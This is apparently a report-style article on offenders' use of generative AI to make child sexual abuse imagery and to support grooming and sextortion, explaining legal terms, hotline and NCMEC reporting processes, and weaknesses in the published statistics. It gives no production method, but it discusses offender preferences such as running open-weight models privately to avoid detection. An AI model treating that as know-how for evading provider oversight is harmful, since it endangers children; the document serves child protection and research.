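# Generative AI in the grooming and sexual exploitation of children: offender use, detection and safeguards

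## What the offences are and who records them

Generative artificial intelligence (generative AI) is software that produces new images, video, sound or text on request. Offenders use it to make sexual images of children, to support grooming and to blackmail children with fabricated pictures. Two non-profit organisations have tracked this since early 2023. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the US reporting system, and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in the UK finds abuse imagery online and works to get it taken down. Much of the public evidence comes from them and from similar bodies in other countries, so it matters what they count and what they call it. Most of the terms are older than generative AI, and some describe its misuse poorly.

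### The terms

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images or videos that show the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. Many statutes still use the older term "child pornography". ECPAT, an international network of organisations against the sexual exploitation of children, advises against that term in its *Terminology Guidelines for the Protection of Children from Sexual Exploitation* (2025), because "pornography" implies consenting adults and a child cannot consent. ECPAT uses "CSAM" more narrowly, for material that shows abuse or focuses on a child's genitals, and uses "child sexual exploitation material" for all material that sexualises a child. Organisations often use the two terms interchangeably, but the difference matters when someone has to decide whether a particular picture is illegal.

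AI CSAM is CSAM made or altered with generative AI. The definition in the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) covers images and videos made entirely or partly with such systems, including scenes with no photographic original and doctored photographs, whether or not the child is recognisable. The narrower term "altered image" means a picture of a real child that someone has made sexual with AI. A nudify tool is an app or function that turns a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. Those who use one against a child are often the child's classmates, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

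Grooming means building a child's trust in order to abuse the child. It can happen online or in person. ECPAT does not require a physical meeting to follow, only that someone contacts a child intending to lure the child into sexual activity of any kind. ECPAT also cites a 2013 British law-enforcement assessment, which found that many offenders seek leverage over a child without first building trust. American figures include grooming under "online enticement", which NCMEC defines as communicating over the internet with someone the sender believes to be a child, with intent to commit a sexual offence or abduction. That category also includes sextortion.

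Sextortion is the use of real or fabricated sexual images to blackmail someone for money, more images or sexual acts. ECPAT prefers "sexual extortion of children" because it thinks "sextortion" trivialises the crime, but NCMEC and the IWF's *Glossary* still use the word. The blackmailer once had to have a genuine intimate picture, or at least claim to have one. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* describes cases in which a child refused to send a picture and the offender fabricated one instead.

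A generative model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large collection of examples, such as captioned pictures, and uses those patterns to produce something new. The IWF explains that a model that has learned the concepts of a child and of sexual activity can combine the two unless safeguards stop it. Where the model runs matters a great deal for child protection. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can filter requests, keep logs, close accounts and report users. Anyone can download an open-weight model (the weights are the numbers that store what the model has learned), change it, and run it on a private computer, where no provider sees the requests or the results. The more familiar labels "open-source" and "closed-source" do not quite match this division, since a company can also run an open model on its own servers and supervise its use. The IWF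 finds that offenders who make AI CSAM prefer models they can run themselves, partly because they fear that a hosted service could trace them.

### Three relations to a real child

Some AI imagery shows a child who does not exist, so police have nobody in the picture to find. The model that produced it may still have been trained on photographs of real children, including photographs of abuse.

Other imagery is made from an ordinary photo of a real child, such as one from a social media page or a school event. No one needs to have touched the child to make it, but the child is identifiable, and people who see the imagery may know the child personally. NCMEC reports that in many of the AI cases where it has identified a victim, the offender was someone in the child's life who had direct access to them.

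For a third group of images, offenders use existing recordings of a child's abuse, sometimes decades old, to make new scenes of that child. The survivor may now be an adult and has no way to stop it.

Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, likewise separate synthetic material of children with no history of abuse from the revictimisation of known survivors. INHOPE, the international association of hotlines, uses three categories in *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026): fictional children, manipulated images of real children, and sexualised images of identifiable children. It has no separate category for children who were abused earlier, though the distinction matters in practice. Police and hotlines may already hold a survivor's images on file, but they will usually have nothing on a schoolgirl whose holiday photo a classmate has altered.

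Sorting an image into one of these groups can be very hard. IWF analysts say they can sometimes recognise an image as synthetic only because they know the victim and know that the scene never took place. That knowledge doesn't help when they have never seen the face before. "No real child" therefore often means only that nobody has yet matched the face to a person. ECPAT warns of the serious mistake of assuming an image is AI-generated when there is a real child to find.

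### What a hotline counts

A hotline is a body that receives reports of CSAM, assesses them and works to have the material removed. It can act only on illegal material, and national laws differ. The IWF applies UK law, which is broad by international standards, and its practice on borderline material is unusually well documented.

A photorealistic sexual abuse image of a child who does not exist counts as CSAM in the UK. The statute covers "pseudo-photographs", which the IWF's *Our MOU, the law and assessing content* explains are images that appear to be photos and appear to show a child, even if they depict no real person. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* says that when analysts cannot tell an AI image from a photograph, they handle it exactly as they would a photograph.

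Drawings, cartoons, manga and computer-made images that are clearly not photographs fall under a different law, the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, as "prohibited images". Possession carries up to three years in prison, and the first prosecution over drawings came in 2011. IWF policy notes that the offence excludes tracings of photographs, because other provisions cover photographs and images derived from them. The IWF records prohibited drawings as non-photographic child sexual abuse imagery, separately from its main figures. Its *Non-photographic child sexual abuse* reports that it found 460 web addresses with such imagery in 2024, but it could get only the three on UK servers taken down. Most countries do not criminalise these drawings, and many hotlines elsewhere do not count them. The IWF therefore put the remaining addresses on a separate list that internet companies may use for blocking,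 and 38 of its 206 member companies subscribed.

The IWF, whose remit is visual material, does not count written stories as CSAM. The only text its *Glossary* includes in CSAM is the manual, meaning instructions for finding or committing abuse. ECPAT points out that under the 2024 UN Convention against Cybercrime, the definition must include visual material and may include written or audio content, so a state can choose to cover stories. NCMEC notifies platforms about "predatory text", such as sexual comments about an identified child victim, but lists it separately from CSAM. A story about an invented child would not qualify as predatory text.

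Sexual role-play with a chatbot that simulates a child is also text, and is not CSAM. Nor does it fit the definition of grooming, because the adult knows they are not in contact with a child. NCMEC does receive reports of this or something close to it, in a small residual class of AI-related reports that includes "chat-based exploitation". Images shown by a chatbot service, however, can be CSAM. Over two months in 2025 the IWF acted on 17 reports of AI CSAM from a single chatbot website. It acted on the images, because the scenarios that the chatbots offered in words were outside its remit, even though its analysts found them disturbing.

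Hotlines used to pass over a good deal of material below the criminal threshold because it was lawful. In October 2025 the IWF began to grade some of it as "exploitative". The IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* describes this category, which covers sexualised images just short of illegality, lawful images of a child whose exploitation is known from other images, and images in which analysts feel sure they see a child but cannot confirm the age. In a little over two months, analysts graded more than 72,000 images as exploitative.

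For photographs, pseudo-photographs and videos above the threshold, British analysts add a grade. They take it from the guideline that judges use in sentencing, which has had three categories since 2014:

- Category A: penetrative sexual activity, sexual activity with an animal, or sadism.
- Category B: sexual activity without penetration.
- Category C: any other indecent image, for example sexual posing.

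Each image or video gets one grade, based only on the most severe content it shows. The grade does not measure how badly a child has suffered. A wholly synthetic video can be category A, while a fake nude that has circulated around a child's entire school is likely to be category C.

### From report to removal

US federal law requires online companies to report suspected CSAM, online enticement and child sex trafficking to NCMEC's CyberTipline once they become aware of it. The tipline dates from 1998 and, because many large platforms are American, in effect serves as a clearing house for the world. By NCMEC's count, companies sent about 99 per cent of the 21.3 million reports the CyberTipline received in 2025. Members of the public can also report to NCMEC or to their own country's hotline, and they do not have to be sure that what they saw was illegal. INHOPE asks them, in *Did you encounter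 content online that you suspect to be illegal?*, never to send the files by email. IWF analysts also search for material themselves.

At the IWF, a trained analyst then assesses the content of every report against UK law. In 2025, about 311,600 of about 451,200 reports contained CSAM or led to it, according to the IWF's *Annual Report 2025*. NCMEC receives far more reports than its staff can read, so its systems recognise files that staff have already labelled, which leaves staff free to look at new ones. It also sorts reports by what police could do with them. A "referral" has enough information to act on, usually details of the user, the imagery and a possible location. An "informational" report lacks that, or concerns a viral image that many people have already reported.

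NCMEC passes reports to police in the place where the offence seems to have happened, and officers there try to identify the offender and the child. In 2025, that place was outside the United States for 77 per cent of reports. Neither NCMEC nor the IWF investigates crimes. In more than a tenth of company reports that year, NCMEC could not work out the location, so it had no local force to send them to.

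The other track depends on where the material is hosted, and the IWF's *How we assess & remove content* sets out the routes. Analysts first trace the server, which in 2025 was outside the UK in over 99 per cent of cases. If it is in the UK, they ask the police whether an investigation is under way, then send the hosting company a notice that it must obey. The material is often removed within hours. If the server is in a country with an INHOPE hotline, the IWF sends the report there through a secure exchange system. INHOPE has 58 member hotlines, and the one in the hosting country makes the final assessment under that country's law. For American servers, the IWF alerts the company and NCMEC at the same time. Where no hotline exists, the report goes through the UK's National Crime Agency and INTERPOL to the local police. If nothing happens within an agreed period, the IWF writes directly to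 the foreign host.

Both tracks depend on the material having passed through a service that somebody could inspect. An image made with an open-weight model on a home computer and never uploaded produces no report. The IWF believes that it does not see a substantial share of AI CSAM because the material is never uploaded or is exchanged in encrypted form.

### Reports, files, victims and offenders

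The numbers that come out of this chain measure different things, though public debate tends to treat them as interchangeable. A report is one notification, which may carry a single file, thousands of files, or only a web address. According to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, the organisation recorded 491 reports with realistic AI CSAM in 2025, and these led its analysts to 8,029 criminal images and videos. Both figures are correct, but the file count makes the problem look about sixteen times larger than the report count does.

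A file is one image or one video, and the same file can be submitted many times. Fewer than half of the 29.4 million images that companies sent to NCMEC in 2025 were unique. Pictures of one child have appeared in submissions to NCMEC more than 1.4 million times over twenty years.

The number of files does not show how many children are victims. The IWF records the apparent age and sex of each child in an ordinary still image but not in a video, and the same child may appear throughout a set. By the end of 2025, NCMEC had classed more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated CSAM and had identified just over 275 victims. The gap reflects large sets that show one child, children who do not exist, and real children whom nobody has identified, but these two figures do not show how much each contributes.

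Many reports do not identify an offender. More than 1.1 million of the AI-related reports that NCMEC received in 2025 concerned suspected CSAM in a single company's training data and included no information about any offender or victim. A report is "actionable" if it contains enough information for police or a hotline to act on. When the IWF says it has "actioned" a report, its analysts have found CSAM and taken steps to have it removed, which they can do without knowing who made it.

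## What the hotline figures measure

According to the IWF hotline's figures, AI CSAM grew by 14, 154 or 26,385 per cent in 2025, depending on what is counted. Images and videos together rose by 14 per cent, the figure given in the IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026). Reports that contained such material rose from 193 to 491, which is the 154 per cent increase in the headline of The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). Videos alone rose from 13 to 3,443, an increase of 26,385 per cent.

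The American figures are even harder to interpret. NCMEC first announced 1.5 million AI-related reports for 2025, but later gave the total as more than 400,000. Most of the original 1.5 million turned out to involve neither AI-generated images nor child abuse.

### The IWF series

The table shows the IWF's counts of realistic AI material. The IWF publishes a combined total of 15,036 images and videos for 2024 and 2025, and the 2024 figures for stills and for all items were calculated from that total by subtraction.

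| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with AI CSAM | 193 | 491 | – |
| Still images | 6,994 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | – |
| Images and videos | 7,007 | 8,029 | – |

Two counts of AI-generated still images for 2025 differ by 74. The IWF's data on images gives 4,586, which matches its total of 8,029 items minus 3,443 videos. The comparison widely reported in the press in autumn 2026 used 4,512 instead. According to Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, analysts assessed 6,310 AI images as illegal in the first six months of 2026, 40 per cent more than the 4,512 in all of 2025. These figures exclude videos, which explains why 4,512 is so far below 8,029 but not why it differs from 4,586. The groups that the IWF lists separately don't explain the difference either, since the 4,586 include 180 collages, and another 81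 non-photographic images are outside the total. A routine revision seems likelier, because other totals for the year have also changed slightly. The IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) gave 3,440 videos in January, three fewer than the later count. Using 4,586 as the base would reduce the rise only from 40 to 38 per cent.

The choice of base year matters more, because still images fell by about a third in 2025, from 6,994 to 4,586. The 6,310 images recorded in early 2026 exceed the 2025 total but not the 2024 total. Analysts were recording images faster than in either previous year (about 1,050 a month, against 380 in 2025 and 580 in 2024), but the rise looks steeper against 2025 alone than against the longer series.

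The IWF counted fewer stills in a year when the tools improved. It suggests that people who make this material may have moved to video, since several open-weight video models came out in 2025, but says this is its analysts' impression and not something it records. The IWF also warns that its totals depend on where analysts search and what the public reports. The same pattern would appear if analysts had spent more time that year on sites with videos.

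The average number of files per report with AI CSAM also changed, from 36 in 2024 to 16 in 2025. The IWF notes in its account of its methods that a single web page can hold hundreds or thousands of images. One large collection can therefore raise a year's file count while adding only one report. A video counts as one file whether it lasts a few seconds or more than an hour, so a total that combines videos and stills is a poor measure of how much footage there is.

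AI material is a small part of what the hotline handles. The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) gives 312,030 confirmed reports of abuse imagery for 2025, up from 291,730 the year before. The IWF's *Internet Watch Foundation Annual Report 2025*, published in April, gives a slightly lower total of 311,610 for 2025. The 491 reports with AI CSAM are about one in 635 of the confirmed reports. Among still images, the share is roughly 1 per cent, or 4,586 of 449,298. Either share fairly describes the hotline's caseload, provided analysts can recognise AI images.

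### How an image gets the AI label

The IWF says that analysts record an item as AI-generated only when its source or metadata (information in the file about its origin) indicates this. In *‘Infinite violations’*, Desmarais (2026) describes a somewhat wider practice, in which analysts also rely on obvious mistakes in the picture or the victim's word. The difference between the two accounts matters less than it would have in 2023, because obvious mistakes have become rare. IWF analysts used to look for an overly polished finish, but in 2025 they found that this no longer worked because many AI images were now grainy, badly lit and ordinary.

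An AI image is counted as a photograph if it looks like a snapshot, has no metadata that reveals its origin and appears on a page that does not mention AI. Metadata is often missing. The IWF accepts that its analysts may have assessed more AI items than they have recorded as AI.

This bias probably grows as the technology improves, which makes it much harder to measure a trend. Suppose, for illustration, that analysts come across 10,000 AI images in each of two years, but recognise 70 per cent of them as AI in the first year and only 45 per cent in the second. The recorded total would fall from 7,000 to 4,500 solely because the pictures had become more realistic. The actual recorded number of AI stills fell by about that much between 2024 and 2025, and the published figures neither show nor rule out that better fakes caused the fall.

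Analysts could also make the opposite error and record a real child as synthetic, if someone posts a genuine photograph, calls it AI, and the analyst relies on that description. This error probably affects the statistics less than the other one, but it would be much worse for the child.

Labelling affects only what analysts see in the first place. Besides encrypted exchanges, material behind paywalls is out of their reach, Desmarais reports.

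### From 1.5 million to 400,000

NCMEC began tracking AI-related reports in January 2023. It received 4,700 that year and 67,000 in 2024. On 31 March 2026, NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) reported more than 1.5 million for 2025, of which 1.1 million came from a single account, Amazon AI Services, and contained nothing anyone could act on.

Before Amazon trains AI models on material from the public web, it compares the files with a database of known abuse imagery, then removes and reports any matches. In 2025 it filed 1,098,047 reports from these scans. Amazon says its staff or contractors later reviewed the reports and found that 4,376 were CSAM and the other 99.60 per cent were false positives, meaning harmless content that the scan had flagged. In a letter of 22 April to Senator Charles Grassley, the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, who had asked about the reports, Amazon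 (2026) explained that it had retracted the 1,093,671 false positives so that NCMEC would have an accurate count. It had also given NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed material where it had them.

The scan produced so many errors by design. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* (2026) quotes an Amazon spokesperson who told Bloomberg that the company deliberately accepted loose matches so as not to miss anything. This is sensible for cleaning training data, because Amazon scanned billions of files and a developer loses little by discarding a million harmless ones. Loose matching makes far less sense for reports to a body that has to look for children and offenders. The spokesperson also told Bloomberg that none of the reports concerned AI-generated material.

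After the retraction, NCMEC changed the total for 2025 on its website to "more than 400,000" and dropped the mention of Amazon. That is about 2 per cent of everything the CyberTipline received in the year. It breaks down like this:

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| A connection with AI, but no information on how anyone used it | 200,000+ |
| A user who used AI on a CSAM file, without text prompts | 145,000+ |
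| A user who uploaded a file and wrote prompts in an attempt to generate CSAM | 30,000+ |
| CSAM that a company found in training data | 12,000+ |
| A user who generated or possessed AI CSAM | 7,000+ |
| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | 3,000+ |

Fewer than 2 per cent of the reports clearly concern someone who generated or possessed AI CSAM. The true share is probably higher. The AI tool may have produced a new image in many of the 145,000 reports in which a user put an abuse file into it, and in some of the 30,000 attempts, but the categories do not show whether the tool produced anything or refused. Half of all reports fall into the largest group, in which even the role of AI is unknown.

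The number of reports classed as unknown use has also grown since NCMEC first published the breakdown, from 133,000 in March to more than 200,000 on the later page. In March, the categories added up to about 330,000 reports. Subtracting Amazon's 1.1 million from the original total of 1.5 million leaves 400,000, so about 70,000 reports had no category. Adding these to the 133,000 gives almost exactly the later figure. NCMEC doesn't explain the change, but the extra reports appear to have been in the total from the start and later added to the unknown group.

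### One checkbox

In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of that year, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet. Amazon had sent 380,000 of them and OpenAI 75,000. The next day the newspaper added a correction, quoted by Techdirt, saying that the figure covered attempts to create material as well as finished material. Amazon's reports involved neither, and Bloomberg did not establish where they came from until January 2026.

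Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, puts much of the blame on the design of the reporting form, which has one "Generative AI" checkbox. Pfefferkorn is a Stanford researcher who had earlier interviewed staff at NCMEC and technology companies about AI CSAM. NCMEC's technical documentation reserves the checkbox for files the company believes are AI-generated, but companies also tick it when they find old abuse photographs in training data, when a user types a request for CSAM, or when a user uploads a known abuse image as part of a prompt. The reports look the same unless the company explains the circumstances in a free-text field.

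Pfefferkorn criticizes NCMEC's public statements as well as its form. NCMEC had known since at least February 2025, when the interviews took place, that companies used the checkbox to mean different things. Yet later that year it published a blog post about an "alarming increase" in AI-related reports without breaking down the number. The press release for a Senate bill then cited NCMEC for the claim that AI-generated material was proliferating. Pfefferkorn asked NCMEC to correct the public record and to add separate options to the form.

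NCMEC replied within days. According to Pfefferkorn's summary, it had begun to modernise the reporting system so that companies could give more detail, work that would take several years. But companies decide almost entirely for themselves what to report, so even a better form will collect only what they choose to enter. Amazon's reports gave almost no detail, omitting the file, its digital fingerprint and any account of where the match had occurred. NCMEC also said it had learned of the false positives only the week before.

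Separate boxes on the form for training data and newly generated images would have kept Amazon's reports out of the headlines about AI-generated material. They would not have revealed the false positives, because Amazon had not yet checked its matches and NCMEC had no files to check. Amazon could have cleared up most of the confusion with two sentences in the free-text field. Pfefferkorn also makes this point, and asks why NCMEC did not get the explanation from Amazon sooner, when reports from that account had risen from an average of 84 a day in 2024 to more than 2,000.

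Pfefferkorn concluded from the Bloomberg investigation that there had never been a massive increase in AI CSAM and that reports of it were few, and Techdirt agreed. The figures that NCMEC published afterwards only partly support this. Excluding Amazon's reports, NCMEC received about 105,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025 and more than 400,000 in the whole year, so nearly 300,000 must have arrived in the second half. Amazon's scans cannot explain this steep rise. It is unclear whether the amount of AI CSAM rose as steeply, because half of the reports lack details of how anyone used AI.

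The 2024 figure may need correcting as well. Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports that year, according to Pfefferkorn. If Amazon ticked the same box on those reports, they make up almost half of the 67,000 AI-related reports for 2024, and reports from all other companies grew even faster from 2024 to 2025 than it appears. Amazon's retraction covers only 2025, and NCMEC still gives 67,000 for 2024.

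### Who labels the files

Companies also leave most of the AI-generated files they send unmarked. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 of the images and videos they received as AI-generated. The companies that sent them had marked just over 11,000, although the form has let them mark individual files since October 2023. Amazon's million reports presumably do not affect this comparison, since they came without files. Oddly, in the same years companies attached the AI label to a vast number of reports that did not concern AI images.

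NCMEC presents the gap as a shortcoming of the companies, and some of them surely could do better, but there are more innocent explanations for part of it. A platform that detects a file by matching it to a known fingerprint doesn't need to look at the picture or find out how it was made. A moderator who does look may be unable to tell. NCMEC's staff can compare files from many companies, which no single platform would see together.

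Whatever the cause, the missing labels slow the work. Police who receive a report need to know whether there may be a child to find, and NCMEC describes the label as critical to how they sort and investigate cases. When companies don't supply it, NCMEC's staff have to identify AI material themselves among the 61.8 million images, videos and other files that arrived in 2025 alone. Their count of 158,000, like the IWF's total, is probably an undercount because sufficiently realistic AI images pass as photographs.

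### The Childlight index

The restated NCMEC total was back in the headlines in November 2026. Childlight, a child-safety research institute at the University of Edinburgh, collects global data on child sexual exploitation in its *Into the Light Index*. On 16 November the index reported that AI-linked reports of child sexual exploitation had risen by more than 8,400 per cent. IBTimes UK covered the figure in *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026).

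EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) shows that Childlight calculated the increase from NCMEC's existing counts of 4,700 reports for 2023 and about 400,000 for 2025. The calculation is correct, and Childlight was right to use the restated total for 2025. The original total of 1.5 million would have given a rise of more than 31,000 per cent. But the increase has every weakness of the NCMEC series, including the many reports that do not establish what part AI played. The 2023 count is also a poor starting point, because that was the first year NCMEC tracked AI, and the form had no option for marking AI files until that October. Some of the growth must reflect companies learning to use the label.

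Childlight found gaps in data collection in 103 countries and territories, according to Radar Digital's *Child exploitation and AI* (2026), which also notes that the AI figures combine quite different uses of the technology. IBTimes UK reports that gaps in the law hide part of the abuse. Where AI CSAM is not a crime, or where nobody records it, official statistics will include almost no cases, however many children are affected.

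### Asking children

A survey by UNICEF, ECPAT and INTERPOL in 11 countries avoids most of these difficulties because it did not depend on anyone finding or reporting an image. The IWF cites its main result, that at least 1.2 million children disclosed that someone had manipulated images of them into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. In some of the countries, this was as many as 1 child in 25.

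The figure of 1.2 million "disclosed" victims is an estimate based on surveys. Researchers ask a sample of children, work out the proportion who say they have been victims, and apply it to all the children the sample represents. Countries with many children therefore contribute heavily to the total, even if their rates are low. The estimate also depends heavily on whom the sample represents. For example, a rate found among teenagers who use the internet would be too high for children in general.

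At rates this low, small errors have large effects. One child in 25 is 4 per cent, or 40 children in a simple random sample of 1,000, and chance alone would give a range of about 2.8 to 5.2 per cent. If 1 per cent of the unaffected children misunderstood the question and answered yes, they would account for roughly 10 of the 40. Undercounting is just as plausible, because children can't report images they don't know about, and some who do know will keep quiet out of shame, particularly if a parent is in the next room.

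The survey also differs from hotline counts because it records what children say they experienced, and nobody assesses the images. Some of the images would plainly be criminal, but others would not meet a legal definition of CSAM. The IWF cites the survey as evidence that its own rising numbers have a parallel abroad, but a single survey gives a figure for only one year, so it cannot show a rise.

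### What the figures can show about prevalence

Prevalence is the share of a population to whom something has happened in a given period. Estimating it requires knowing how many children were affected and how many could have been. Of the figures above, only the survey provides both numbers. Despite its uncertainties, it is the best available evidence on how many children have had their pictures altered. It does not cover the other kinds of AI CSAM, because a survey of schoolchildren leaves out adult survivors whose old abuse images offenders have reworked and cannot count images of children who do not exist.

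The IWF's trained analysts assessed 8,029 AI files as illegal in 2025, so at least that many existed, apart from the occasional photograph mislabelled as AI. The files are also good evidence of what the material looks like and what current tools can produce. The counts are much weaker evidence of growth. The jump from 13 videos to 3,443 is too large for changes in searching or labelling to explain, and it fits what analysts say about the quality of video models. But those changes alone could easily produce a difference of 14 per cent, or even 40.

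NCMEC's report totals reflect companies' behaviour as much as offenders'. One company's decision about how loosely to match files almost quadrupled the national figure for 2025. The totals still help in estimating how many staff NCMEC needs, because false reports take up capacity too, and the breakdown by type shows where companies find misuse. The 158,000 labelled files are a better starting point for estimating the amount of AI CSAM itself, as a minimum for three years of submissions.

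NCMEC's count of about 275 identified victims is a minimum. It would rise if more cases reached NCMEC or police looked harder, even if offending stayed the same. The count is consistent with the survey's figure of 1.2 million, because a picture that pupils share by phone may never reach a hotline.

Better estimates are possible with existing technology. If UNICEF and its partners asked similar samples the same questions every few years, they would learn whether more children are affected. The IWF could closely examine a random sample of the images it has recorded as photographs for signs of AI, and publish the share its analysts had missed. Even a rough result would help to show whether AI-generated still images became rarer in 2025 or only harder to recognise.

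## Synthetic and altered abuse imagery

As of June 2023, the IWF had found AI CSAM at only seven addresses on the open web. Most of the images its analysts saw that year showed one stiffly posed child with an airbrushed finish. By 2025 they were seeing videos with several people, changing settings and synthetic voices. Much of this material harms real children, including children who know the offender, survivors whose earlier abuse was recorded, and pupils whose classmates altered their photos.

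### From stills to video

The IWF took its first large sample from a single forum on the dark web, which people reach with software that hides their location. Users posted 20,254 AI images there in one month, according to Stella Polaris' *Internet Watch Foundation*, and analysts assessed 11,108 of them. Of these, 2,978 broke British law, including 2,562 that were realistic enough for the law to treat them as photographs, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Worst nightmares’ come true* (2023). In March and April 2024, analysts assessed more than 12,000 new images from the same forum. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse a ‘stark vision of the future’* (2024) reports that more than 3,500 were criminal.

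The realistic share rose only from 86 to about 90 per cent between the two samples, but this understates how much the images improved, because most criminal images in 2023 already met the legal test of looking like a photograph. The improvement is clearer in their content, since early images rarely showed more than one figure, while later ones combined several people in complicated scenes. By 2026 the IWF reported that its analysts no longer found irregularities in AI images, apart from slight blurring that an untrained person would struggle to notice.

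AI video appeared later than still images and improved faster. Analysts first encountered AI videos in early 2024, according to the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) report *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*. These were deepfakes, in which AI had put a known victim's face onto a woman in an existing pornographic film. The first fully synthetic video appeared soon afterwards and looked like a choppy series of photos. Analysts found nine deepfake videos on the dark-web forum in spring 2024, after finding none there the previous October. The IWF judged at the time that fully synthetic videos could not yet pass for real footage, but predicted that they soon would.

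In the first half of 2025, the IWF found 1,286 AI-generated abuse videos, most of them so realistic that UK law treated them as actual footage, The Japan Times reported. According to the IWF, the videos developed over that year from simple clips into films with several characters and locations, and the more recent ones also had synthetic speech. The software still renders crowded scenes poorly, mostly in the background.

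### How severe the material is

Analysts graded 65 per cent of the AI videos they found in 2025 as category A, the most severe of the three British grades, and 30 per cent as category B, which leaves about 5 per cent in category C. Of the other criminal videos they assessed that year, 43 per cent were category A.

The IWF takes the difference as a sign that offenders use AI to make more extreme material than they could otherwise get. This is plausible, since the maker of a synthetic video needs neither access to a child nor an existing recording. But the two groups may also differ for other reasons. The non-AI videos include footage that children were pressured into filming of themselves, which may often fall into a lower category, and analysts may have found many of the AI videos in places where users favour extreme material.

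The category A share also fell during the year, from 78 per cent in the first six months (1,006 of 1,286 videos) to about 57 per cent of the remaining 2,157 or so videos in the second half. The second-half figures come from subtracting the first-half figures from the annual totals. A few websites or prolific makers could produce a change of that size. Even the lower share is well above the 43 per cent for other videos, so the difference is probably real, but its size depends heavily on where analysts looked.

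Still images show a different pattern. The table gives the category A share in each IWF sample. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published totals.

| Sample | Category A |
|---|---|
| AI stills, one forum, September 2023 | 22% |
| AI stills, same forum, spring 2024 | 32% |
| AI stills, hotline, 2024 | about 40% |
| AI stills, hotline, 2025 | 23% |
| Other criminal stills, hotline, 2025 | 15% |
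| AI videos, hotline, first half of 2025 | 78% |
| AI videos, hotline, second half of 2025 | about 57% |
| Other criminal videos, hotline, 2025 | 43% |

On the forum, severity rose by ten percentage points in about half a year. At the hotline, AI stills became less severe from 2024 to 2025, while AI video increased rapidly. In 2025, 64 per cent of AI stills were in category C, the least severe, compared with 50 per cent of other criminal stills, according to the IWF. AI stills were also more likely than other stills to be in the most severe category.

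Category A material made up about 40 per cent of the hotline's AI stills and videos combined in both years. The figures suggest that much of the most severe content moved from stills to video without growing much as a share of all files, although the IWF describes AI CSAM as increasingly extreme. The shift to video is still a change for the worse, because a realistic video can show far more than a single picture.

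### Girls, boys and ages

Girls appeared in 97 per cent of the AI stills from 2025 for which analysts recorded a sex. The share has changed little since the first sample. Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly* gives more than 99 per cent for 2023, and the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* gives 98 per cent for 2024. Pandey gives 98 per cent for the first half of 2026.

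These figures don't show that girls appear more often in AI imagery than in other CSAM. HEJNU, a network of Ugandan health journalists, reports that girls were 98 per cent of the identified victims in all the material that INHOPE's hotlines processed in 2025. If that figure is right, AI CSAM follows the pattern of abuse imagery in general. The 97 per cent figure also covers only stills, not videos, which are the fastest-growing part of the material. The IWF's published breakdown of AI videos for 2025 gives their severity but not the sex of the children.

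Boys are far more prominent in some other offences. They make 95 per cent of the sextortion reports that British under-18s submit about their own images, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*. The foundation also notes that younger boys are more likely than girls to appear in commercially produced abuse material.

The children in AI stills look younger than those in other imagery. In 2025, the largest group in AI stills, at 44 per cent, appeared to be seven to ten years old, whereas the largest group in other stills appeared to be 11 to 13. The group aged three to six grew fastest in AI stills. The IWF suggests this may be because some image generators imitate early puberty less convincingly. It also cautions that makers produce large sets showing the same child, so one prolific maker's preference can shift the age distribution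 even if other offenders' preferences stay the same.

### What the samples leave out

The IWF has two kinds of sample, and neither represents all AI CSAM. The studies of 2023 and 2024 covered one forum whose members had gone there specifically for abuse imagery. The annual hotline figures come from public reports and analysts' own searches, and most of the AI material in them is from the open web. Between April 2023 and March 2024, analysts assessed 375 reports of suspected AI material and found criminal AI images in 70, almost none of them from the dark web. Comparing the forum in 2023 with the hotline in 2025 therefore partly compares two groups of offenders.

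Analysts rely largely on the source to say that an image is AI-generated, so the hotline's figures over-represent makers who advertise their use of AI. The figures probably miss many who sell synthetic images as photographs.

Hotlines also see very few of the fake nudes that circulate in schools, most of which are likely to be category C. If the hotline received all of them, the category A share would fall, perhaps steeply, although no child would be safer. The severity figures are therefore good evidence of what offenders publish where analysts can look, but not of what a typical victim of AI CSAM has suffered.

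### Children the offender knows

NCMEC identified more than 275 direct victims of AI CSAM in 2024 and 2025, and many of the offenders had direct access to them. This is the best evidence that the offender is often someone close to the child. Police who find altered images of a suspect's relative or neighbour therefore have good reason to ask whether the suspect has also abused the child in person.

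However, the cases in which police identify the child are probably not typical. When police seize a suspect's computer, they can recognise the suspect's niece far more easily than a stranger's child whose photo came from a public website. NCMEC's count will therefore tend to overrepresent offenders who know the child.

Offenders no longer need to be close to a child to make an abuse image of them. In Fortune (2026), researchers at Thorn, an American child-safety non-profit, point out that offenders can now use a photo from a school soccer team's web page as source material. British police and the IWF gave parents a similar warning in July 2026. Parents can post fewer pictures, but they have little control over what schools, clubs and other families publish.

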